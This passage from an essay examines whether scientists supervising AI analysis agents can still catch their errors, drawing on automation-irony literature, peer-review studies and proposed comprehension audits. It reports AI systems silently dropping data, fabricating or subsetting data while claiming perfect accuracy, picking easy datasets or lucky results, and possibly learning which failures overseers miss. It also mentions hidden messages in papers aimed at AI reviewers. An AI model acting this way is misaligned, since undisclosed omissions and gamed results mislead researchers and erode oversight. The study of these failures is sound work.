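While collecting the dates on which counties changed their rules, Straus also noticed a problem that counting rows would not have revealed. California had sent every voter a postal ballot since 2020, but the agent counted a county as voting by mail only after it adopted a particular state law. When Straus counted all of California's counties as voting by mail from 2020 onwards, the estimate rose to 0.9 points.

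Zhang's claim is still too strong. Many senior scientists supervise analyses they no longer do themselves. The head of a large laboratory may not have written code for fifteen years and can still see that a student's result is suspiciously large. Checking can also be much easier than doing. Anyone can ask how many counties there are and how many the agent used, even if they couldn't write the code.

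One of Zhang's examples counts against the claim. Zhang says that a researcher who has never calculated a variance inflation factor by hand can't assess an AI's use of it. This factor measures how much the explanatory variables in an analysis overlap. A researcher needs to know what a high value means and what to do about it, but can safely leave the arithmetic to a machine, as with long division.

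Defenders of P2 can reply that senior scientists once did the work themselves. Their laboratories may rely on those old skills, just as the automated plants of Bainbridge's day may have relied on operators who had once run them by hand. A scientist who has used agents since their first day as a student has no such skills. This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully defend Zhang's claim, because senior scientists also supervise methods that became common only after they had stopped doing analyses. For those methods, they must rely on something more general than practice with the method, such as a sense of how data go wrong.

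Senior scientists also have people working for them who know what happened to the data. A student who finds 200 counties without income records will probably ask what to do about them. Hall didn't have to rebuild the data because Straus did it, so the check still depended on somebody who could do the work. An agent could fill part of this role if the scientist told it to report every record it drops. Straus and Hall complain that Claude Code kept poor records of its decisions, but they think their instructions may have been partly to blame.

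Perhaps people can learn to judge analyses without years of producing them. Zhang recommends teaching students methods as a foundation for evaluation, and a course could have them look for faults in a hundred flawed analyses instead of cleaning data. The closest evidence, from Kessel and Wickens's experiments, is discouraging, because people who trained by watching an autopilot detected failures less well than people who trained by controlling the system. But those experiments involved following a target with a control stick, which is very different from reading a statistical analysis. Nobody seems to have compared training scientists by having them judge analyses with training them by having them produce analyses.

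So a weaker form of P2 is probably true. To judge an analysis well, a person must have done enough of them to know what can go wrong, though nobody knows how many that is. The person doesn't have to remain able to do one quickly or without help.

### Fading skills, reading results and other ways to practise

If that is right, P3 is a smaller problem for experienced scientists than for pilots. Data analysis depends on cognitive skills, which seem to fade most, but a scientist who has forgotten a procedure can look it up. A reference won't prompt them to suspect that some counties are missing from the data, and someone who has never cleaned data may never have learned to suspect it. This worry is more serious because, in experiments, newcomers learned less when an AI did the exercise for them.

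Leonel da Silva and colleagues draw the same distinction for laboratories where robots do the experiments. They say experienced scientists know how a pipette feels when something is wrong, but young scientists may never learn this. They also expect experienced scientists to lose such skills eventually, but give no measurements of either effect.

According to P4, watching is no substitute for practice. A scientist who receives a finished table doesn't even watch the analysis being done, but they can experiment with it in a way that a plant operator can't experiment with a plant. They can put the rural counties back or remove the adjustment for income, and see within minutes how the estimate changes. This is practice with feedback, and a mistake harms nobody. P4 is therefore true of a scientist who just accepts the table, but much less true of one who experiments with the code.

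Scientists do at least say they are wary. Leonel da Silva and colleagues report a survey by the publisher Wiley in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share who worried about AI making things up rose from 51% to 64%. But people who worry about errors in general may not look for them in a particular table.

P5 is the weakest premise when the argument is applied to science. An operator who practises on the real plant makes mistakes that cost money, but a scientist can repeat an old analysis by hand and lose only time. A research group could have someone redo a random one in twenty of its agent's analyses, which would keep people in practice and show how often the agent makes mistakes.

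But the group may not be willing to take the time. Straus dated his audit five days after Hall released a paper that the agent had taken less than an hour to produce, and Straus and Hall say they had worked quickly. Few groups would do such an audit for every study. Leonel da Silva and colleagues argue that research policy rewards the output that AI makes possible and underfunds the slow work of validating it. If so, scientists would have time to stay in practice but little reason to.

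### When the agent is the better analyst

Suppose the scientist does notice the missing counties and asks about them. The agent answers that it left them out deliberately, because estimating their incomes would have distorted the result more than omitting them. Suppose also that the agent is right about such matters more often than the scientist. The scientist must then decide whose judgement to accept, which is the central problem of the checking argument.

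The scientist has more time than Bainbridge's operator, which solves part of this problem. They can go through the code line by line afterwards to see whether the agent did what it said, but this won't show whether leaving out the counties was wise. Even a scientist in perfect practice would have the same difficulty if the agent's judgement were better than theirs.

The scientist needs tests that don't depend on their judgement being better than the agent's. They could invent data for 1,000 counties with a known true effect, delete 200 income records and see whether the agent's method recovers that effect. They could also estimate the missing incomes in several ways. If the effect stays close to 2 points with each estimate, they don't have to decide who was right. If it falls to 0.5 with some of them, they can report that the answer depends on the missing records. A second AI might help,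 but not if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

### Endsley's five ironies of AI

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, thinks many of the problems Bainbridge described apply equally to AI. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, she adds five more, most of which make checking harder.

Her first irony is that AI is still not very intelligent, so people will have to make up for its faults. This adds little to P1, and her description of AI is out of date. In 2023 she wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase information and predict the next word, but an agent has since extended a published study in under an hour. People now have to check agents because even capable ones still make errors without any warning.

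Her second irony is that the more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less people understand it. Bainbridge was writing about decisions that engineers could fully specify, but nobody writes out the rules of a system that learns from data, and its behaviour can change over time. An agent that reported missing records in March may drop them without comment after an update in April. The scientist's knowledge of the agent is then out of date, even though they have forgotten nothing. Bainbridge's paper doesn't consider this problem, and practice at data analysis wouldn't solve it.

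People can often compensate for an unreliable machine by paying more attention when they sense that they have lost track. Endsley's third irony is that they become worse at compensating in this way as AI becomes more capable. She cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness were barely related to their measured awareness. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed the car's autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% said it had made them more complacent. Bainbridge recommended practice, but Endsley's evidence suggests that people may not know they have a problem and so may see no need to practice.

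The fourth irony is that more intelligent AI is more obscure, which makes its limitations and biases harder to find. Endsley adds that the AI's answer influences the person checking it. People tend to start from the machine's recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it. A scientist who has already seen the figure of 2 points may easily think of reasons it is plausible. Bainbridge worried about what operators should do if they disagreed with the computer, but if Endsley is right, they may not disagree often enough.

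Her last irony is that people find it harder to judge how far to trust an AI that communicates naturally. Normally they consider where information came from, how old it is and whether any of it conflicts. The scientist would hesitate over a spreadsheet with 200 empty cells, but the agent's fluent summary doesn't show those gaps. Bainbridge had a similar worry about displays that are too easy to read, but she was concerned with how much operators would learn rather than how much they would believe.

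The last four ironies support the checking argument more than the lost-practice argument, because they would be problems even for a scientist who had lost no skill. Endsley also says that people who can't perform a complex cognitive task are much less able to detect when an AI fails at it, which is close to P2. But she acknowledges that there has been relatively little research on how AI affects these skills.

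She also presents most of the ironies as steady trends, with every improvement in the AI making things harder for people. But a more capable agent might be more likely to detect the missing income records and report them to the scientist. The stakes also matter, as Endsley accepts in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, where she says that people can live with a bad film recommendation but not with similar failures in high-risk industries.

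### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further than Endsley and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an agent must approve its steps, follow a record of its work that grows faster than they can read, and keep their own goal in mind. Eventually they approve requests without reading them carefully. The agent also does the thinking that would have kept their judgement in practice, so they become less able to supervise it even when they try.

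Much of this is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents, but Mitchell and colleagues add that the machine may get worse too. Companies often train AI systems on people's ratings and approvals. Suppose a tired scientist approves the county study because its summary is short and confident, and the company counts this as a success. Training will then favour short, confident summaries, and the next scientist will find it harder to notice that something is missing. An agent might also learn which failures people overlook. In Bainbridge's plants, operators could become less skilled, but the automatic controllers did not learn from the operators' inattention.

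Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and have not tested it. It depends on companies treating approval as a sign of good work. Companies could instead compare approvals with independent checks, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and reward the agent for results that turned out to be right.

Their evidence that supervisors decline is also weaker than their slogan. It includes software developers' accounts of losing concentration, research on people who rely too much on AI, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of this concerns people who use AI but may not be supervising it, and none of it follows supervisors for years. It shows that people often supervise agents badly, but the cause could as easily be boredom or misplaced trust as lost skill.

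They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and a person must keep up with its plan as it unfolds. This is a good reply for an agent that can delete files or move money. But a finished county study is more like the document, because nothing happens until the scientist decides to use it. Their argument is weaker for scientists who check completed analyses than for people who must approve an agent's actions as it works.

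Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that people rarely read explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with one. They recommend combining better tools with changes in how people work, such as regular breaks and regular practice without AI.

Some of their remedies would suit a research group. Before looking at the agent's table, the scientist could write down how many counties it should include and roughly how large an effect they expect. This would keep the agent's answer from swaying them, and here the number of counties alone would expose the error. The group could also plant known errors, such as removing 20 counties from a finished analysis, to see whether the person checking it notices. To avoid the loss of trust that Bainbridge feared from deliberate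 failures, the group could tell people in advance that it will plant errors, and remove them before anyone uses the results. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use records of how well people check to judge their performance.

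## How well do scientists catch errors in AI-generated analyses?

Medical journals were planting errors in papers to test their peer reviewers long before AI could write a paper. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses in design, analysis or interpretation to a paper that the British Medical Journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

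In the same year, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote an entirely fictitious paper about a migraine treatment for *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* It contained ten major errors, and the 203 reviewers who sent in a report found about a third of them. Of these reviewers, 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

Training seems to help only a little. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper. Some then attended a workshop or used a self-study package, but the averages for the next two papers were only 2.7 and 3.0.

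These counts probably make reviewers look worse than they are. Someone who finds two fatal errors may reject a paper without listing the other seven. On the other hand, a careful reader could find every planted error in the text, whereas a paper on free bus passes might never mention that 200 counties are missing from its data.

Most of these reviewers were presumably active researchers, so being out of practice can't explain why they missed so much. The low scores also limit how much worse a loss of skill could make peer review. A reviewer who finds 30% of the errors misses 70%, so a reviewer who found none would miss only about 1.4 times as many. A scientist who checks an analysis for their own group can see the data and the code and may catch far more than 30%, so losing that skill could multiply the number of missed errors by much more.

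### Errors that the paper doesn't show

Some AI systems now carry out a whole study, from the idea to the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on machine-learning research. In this field, a program learns from training data, and researchers compare versions of it on validation data, then measure its accuracy on test data kept out of both steps. The task was to work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles". Luo and colleagues invented the task so that it would be new to the systems.

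The researchers looked for four kinds of failure, one of which is choosing easy data to make a method look good. Each system had to pick four datasets from a list of 20 that showed the best earlier score on each. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the list showed no scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

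Another failure is data leakage, in which a program learns from the test data and so gets a misleadingly high score. To check for this, Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test sequences the wrong label. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should then have scored only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would have been suspicious. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory looked at the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and in three of those it reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. Its papers didn't mention this, and The AI Scientist v2's papers didn't always mention it, so readers of the papers that left it out would have had no warning.

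Researchers can also mislead by reporting whichever measure makes their method look best. To test whether AI systems do this, Luo and colleagues defined two equally good measures and corrupted the test data so that results looked worse on one of them. The systems did not favour the measure with better results, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs.

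The last failure is running many experiments and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test data. Luo and colleagues had each system choose among five finished experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. A reader who sees only the winning experiment can't tell that its score was partly luck.

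Luo and colleagues then asked how easily a checker could find these failures. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, so a checker that guessed would be right half the time. The checker saw either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs, which record what the system did at each step.

| Flaw | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
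|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The checker was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these results don't show how well scientists would do. It also had an advantage over most scientists, because it had instructions specifying which flaw to look for and how to recognise it. Luo and colleagues added leakage by hand because the systems' own work had none. They describe changing the code and the logs but not the paper, and if the paper stayed the same, nobody could have found the leakage by reading it.

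The comparison is still useful because real papers also leave things out. A newer model or an expert scientist would probably do better than this checker if given the logs and code, but neither can find an omission by reading a paper that contains no trace of it.

Even with the logs and code, the checker missed 22% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. Suppose one project in ten has a particular flaw. Out of 1,000 projects, this checker would flag 78 of the 100 flawed ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones. A scientist would have to investigate all 348, and more than three-quarters of them would be sound.

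Luo and colleagues want journals to require logs and code with AI-generated papers. Journals already ask researchers to disclose that they used AI, but not which choices it influenced. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) suggests that researchers keep a brief record of those choices as they work, so that others can check them. This would be much quicker to read than a full log. But a scientist who doesn't know that the agent dropped 200 counties can't record that decision, so the agent's own log would still be necessary.

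### What scientists do with AI's answers

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a task required more scientific expertise. OpenAI's summary describes this as scientists staying involved after they delegate a task.

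Follow-up requests are a weak measure of checking. *科学家拿AI干什么* (智东西, 2026) explains that the researchers counted any request for ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. The rate was highest for writing and communication, at 38%, where many follow-ups may have been about style. This measure would count a scientist who only asks for a shorter version of the county table, but miss one who opens the spreadsheet and counts the rows. Even a scientist who asks ChatGPT whether its answer is right is relying on the same system that may have made the mistake.

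The figure also doesn't measure how many errors there were or how many the scientists found. The most dangerous errors are those that give a scientist no reason to follow up. A rate of one-third could therefore be consistent with excellent or very poor checking.

OpenAI employs two of the study's researchers and pays the third as a contractor. Critics also objected that the sample included only people interested in using AI, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), which relays a report from Nature. They added that software had sorted the messages to protect the scientists' privacy, so nobody could verify the categories by reading them.

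Surveys and interviews suggest that scientists check AI output and find it a burden. Of the participants who answered a survey about OpenAI's plan, 45% named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, the most common complaint. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a report by the research institute Ai2, describes interviews with 17 scientists. Several said they compared AI answers with the original publications, which wouldn't appear in OpenAI's count unless they then went back to ChatGPT. They also wanted to know which sources an agent had left out and whether it had used the method they had asked for.

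In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google and found substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, enough time for a good deal of checking, but they put most of it into more research and reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

None of this work tested the scientists without AI, either before or after they began using it, so it can't show whether they are losing the skill of catching errors. Researchers could find out by giving scientists a set of analyses with planted errors before they start using agents and a similar set a year later, then comparing their results with those of colleagues who kept doing analyses by hand. If both groups got worse at the same rate, the agents would not be the cause.

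Much of the worry about scientists still rests on anecdote and imagination. One early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach later. *The Competence Crisis* (Wessel, Feitosa and Kochanthara, 2026) tells a story set in 2035, in which a reviewer receives a polished paper on connecting computers to the brain. The AI has used a method designed for computer networks, which would cause seizures. The reviewer finds the error in five minutes with an old script, but the researchers, who trained with AI, had never thought to look. The story clearly illustrates P2 and P3, and Wessel and colleagues present it as a prompt for discussion, not a forecast.

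### Thinner reviews of code

Software projects leave better records of checking than laboratories do. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review and comment on before they accept it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares pull requests in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations across two periods: early 2024, before programmers commonly used AI agents, and the nine months to June 2026.

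People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave every contributor equal weight, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific contributors. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of them, down from about half in 2024. The fall was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

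Comments fell more sharply than reviews. By June 2026, code with signs of AI use received 36% as many comments per line as code had in early 2024, and other code received 46% as many. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reviewers are paying less attention.

Reviewers may instead be spreading the same attention over more code. The typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code as in 2024. If comments per line fell by about half over the same period, reviewers may have written more comments in total. Either way, each line gets less scrutiny. Fewer comments per line would do little harm, though, if AI writes more lines for the same job or makes fewer of the small mistakes that reviewers used to comment on. The data don't show how many errors got through.

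These projects are also an imperfect guide to science. Programmers formally review each other's changes, whereas many scientists have nobody who must approve an analysis before they use it. At the leading AI companies, where research consists largely of code, some people have mostly stopped reading it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

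### Examining the people as well as the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for leading AI companies. Independent experts would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to find out whether they understand it. An auditor would pick a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and study it before telling the team. The team would then have to meet with the auditor at short notice, so its members wouldn't have time to learn what they should already have known.

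The people in the meeting are those who directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it AI did. They must be familiar with the findings and explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. No one person has to understand everything, as long as someone on the team can explain each important part. They don't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since often no expert could.

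If the team fails, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would face no punishment, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If a share *p* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* randomly chosen audits is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of one in four, 17 audits give a 99% chance. With a rate of one in twenty, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. The method is therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but poor at finding an isolated case.

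A similar examination could work for the county study. An auditor would ask how many counties the estimate is based on, and a scientist who answered "all 1,000" would have to find out what happened before publishing. Expecting such questions might also make scientists check more carefully beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

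But a scientist can understand an analysis and still miss its errors. One who knows that 200 counties are missing, and wrongly believes this doesn't matter, might answer every question fluently. The auditors would have to be expert enough to notice the mistake, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that such experts are scarce. Companies might also put pressure on auditors they pay. The audits are still only a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues want to begin with a pilot that has no binding consequences.

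### Redoing a sample and planting errors

Straus's audit of the voting-by-mail study showed that redoing an analysis by hand can uncover real omissions, but one audit can't show how often agents make them. Estimating that requires redoing a random sample of analyses. If one analysis in twenty has a serious error, and redoing an analysis always reveals it, a research group must redo 14 to have an even chance of finding at least one. A group that redoes one in twenty would have produced about 280 analyses by then, around 14 of them with serious errors.

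Random samples are therefore better for keeping people in practice and estimating the error rate than for protecting people who rely on a particular result. A group should always redo an analysis before a minister acts on it.

Planting errors, by contrast, shows what share of them the checker catches. If a group plants 20 errors over a year and its scientists find six, it knows that they catch roughly 30% of errors of that kind. The peer-review experiments show that this method works for testing people, and Luo and colleagues used it to test an AI checker. The results apply only to errors like the planted ones, though, and somebody has to think of those. Reviewers improved only slightly after training, which suggests that it is easier to measure how much people miss than to reduce it.

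### AI reviewers

许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used AI to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review.

Tests of AI reviewers have been discouraging so far. When Luo and colleagues' checker was given only the paper, 51% of its verdicts were right, little better than guessing. They also cite SPOT, a 2025 test in which language models did not reliably find errors in academic manuscripts. Newer models may do better, but some researchers have hidden messages in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI, and Luo and colleagues cite evidence that this works quite well.

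However, *TASTE* is about choosing promising ideas, and a model that is bad at this may still be good at detecting that a table has lost 200 rows. Luo and colleagues' checker does something closer to this kind of error detection, and about three-quarters of its verdicts were right when it had the logs and code.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves it adequate. The rule is sensible for AI systems that build their own successors, where a mistake could be very hard to undo. In ordinary science, human reviewers don't meet that standard either, since they missed about two-thirds or more of the major errors in the experiments. A journal editor needs to know whether an AI and a person together find more errors than the person alone, and how many false alarms they have to deal with.

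### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. A mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that every step follows from the ones before it. Tedium and fluent explanations don't affect the result, and the check works even if the person who receives the proof couldn't have found it. Unlike comprehension audits, this method is already in regular use.

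A person must still judge whether the computer has proved the right statement. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program never miscounts the records in a file, and writes this as "the true number minus the program's number is always 0". In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 minus 5 is 0. The statement is therefore true even of a program that counts five records when there are three. Lean would accept a correct proof of it, and the programmer would wrongly conclude that the program counts correctly.

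Checking a statement is usually much easier than checking a long proof, so this saves a lot of work. But the person checking needs to know the subject and the formal language well enough to notice what a definition leaves out, and people who only receive finished proofs might not learn to do that.

Proof checking helps less with data analysis. A computer could verify that a formula gives the correct average effect if the counties without income records are like the others. It can't prove that they are, because that depends on facts about the country. The scientist would have to find out which counties lack records and whether they have any buses.
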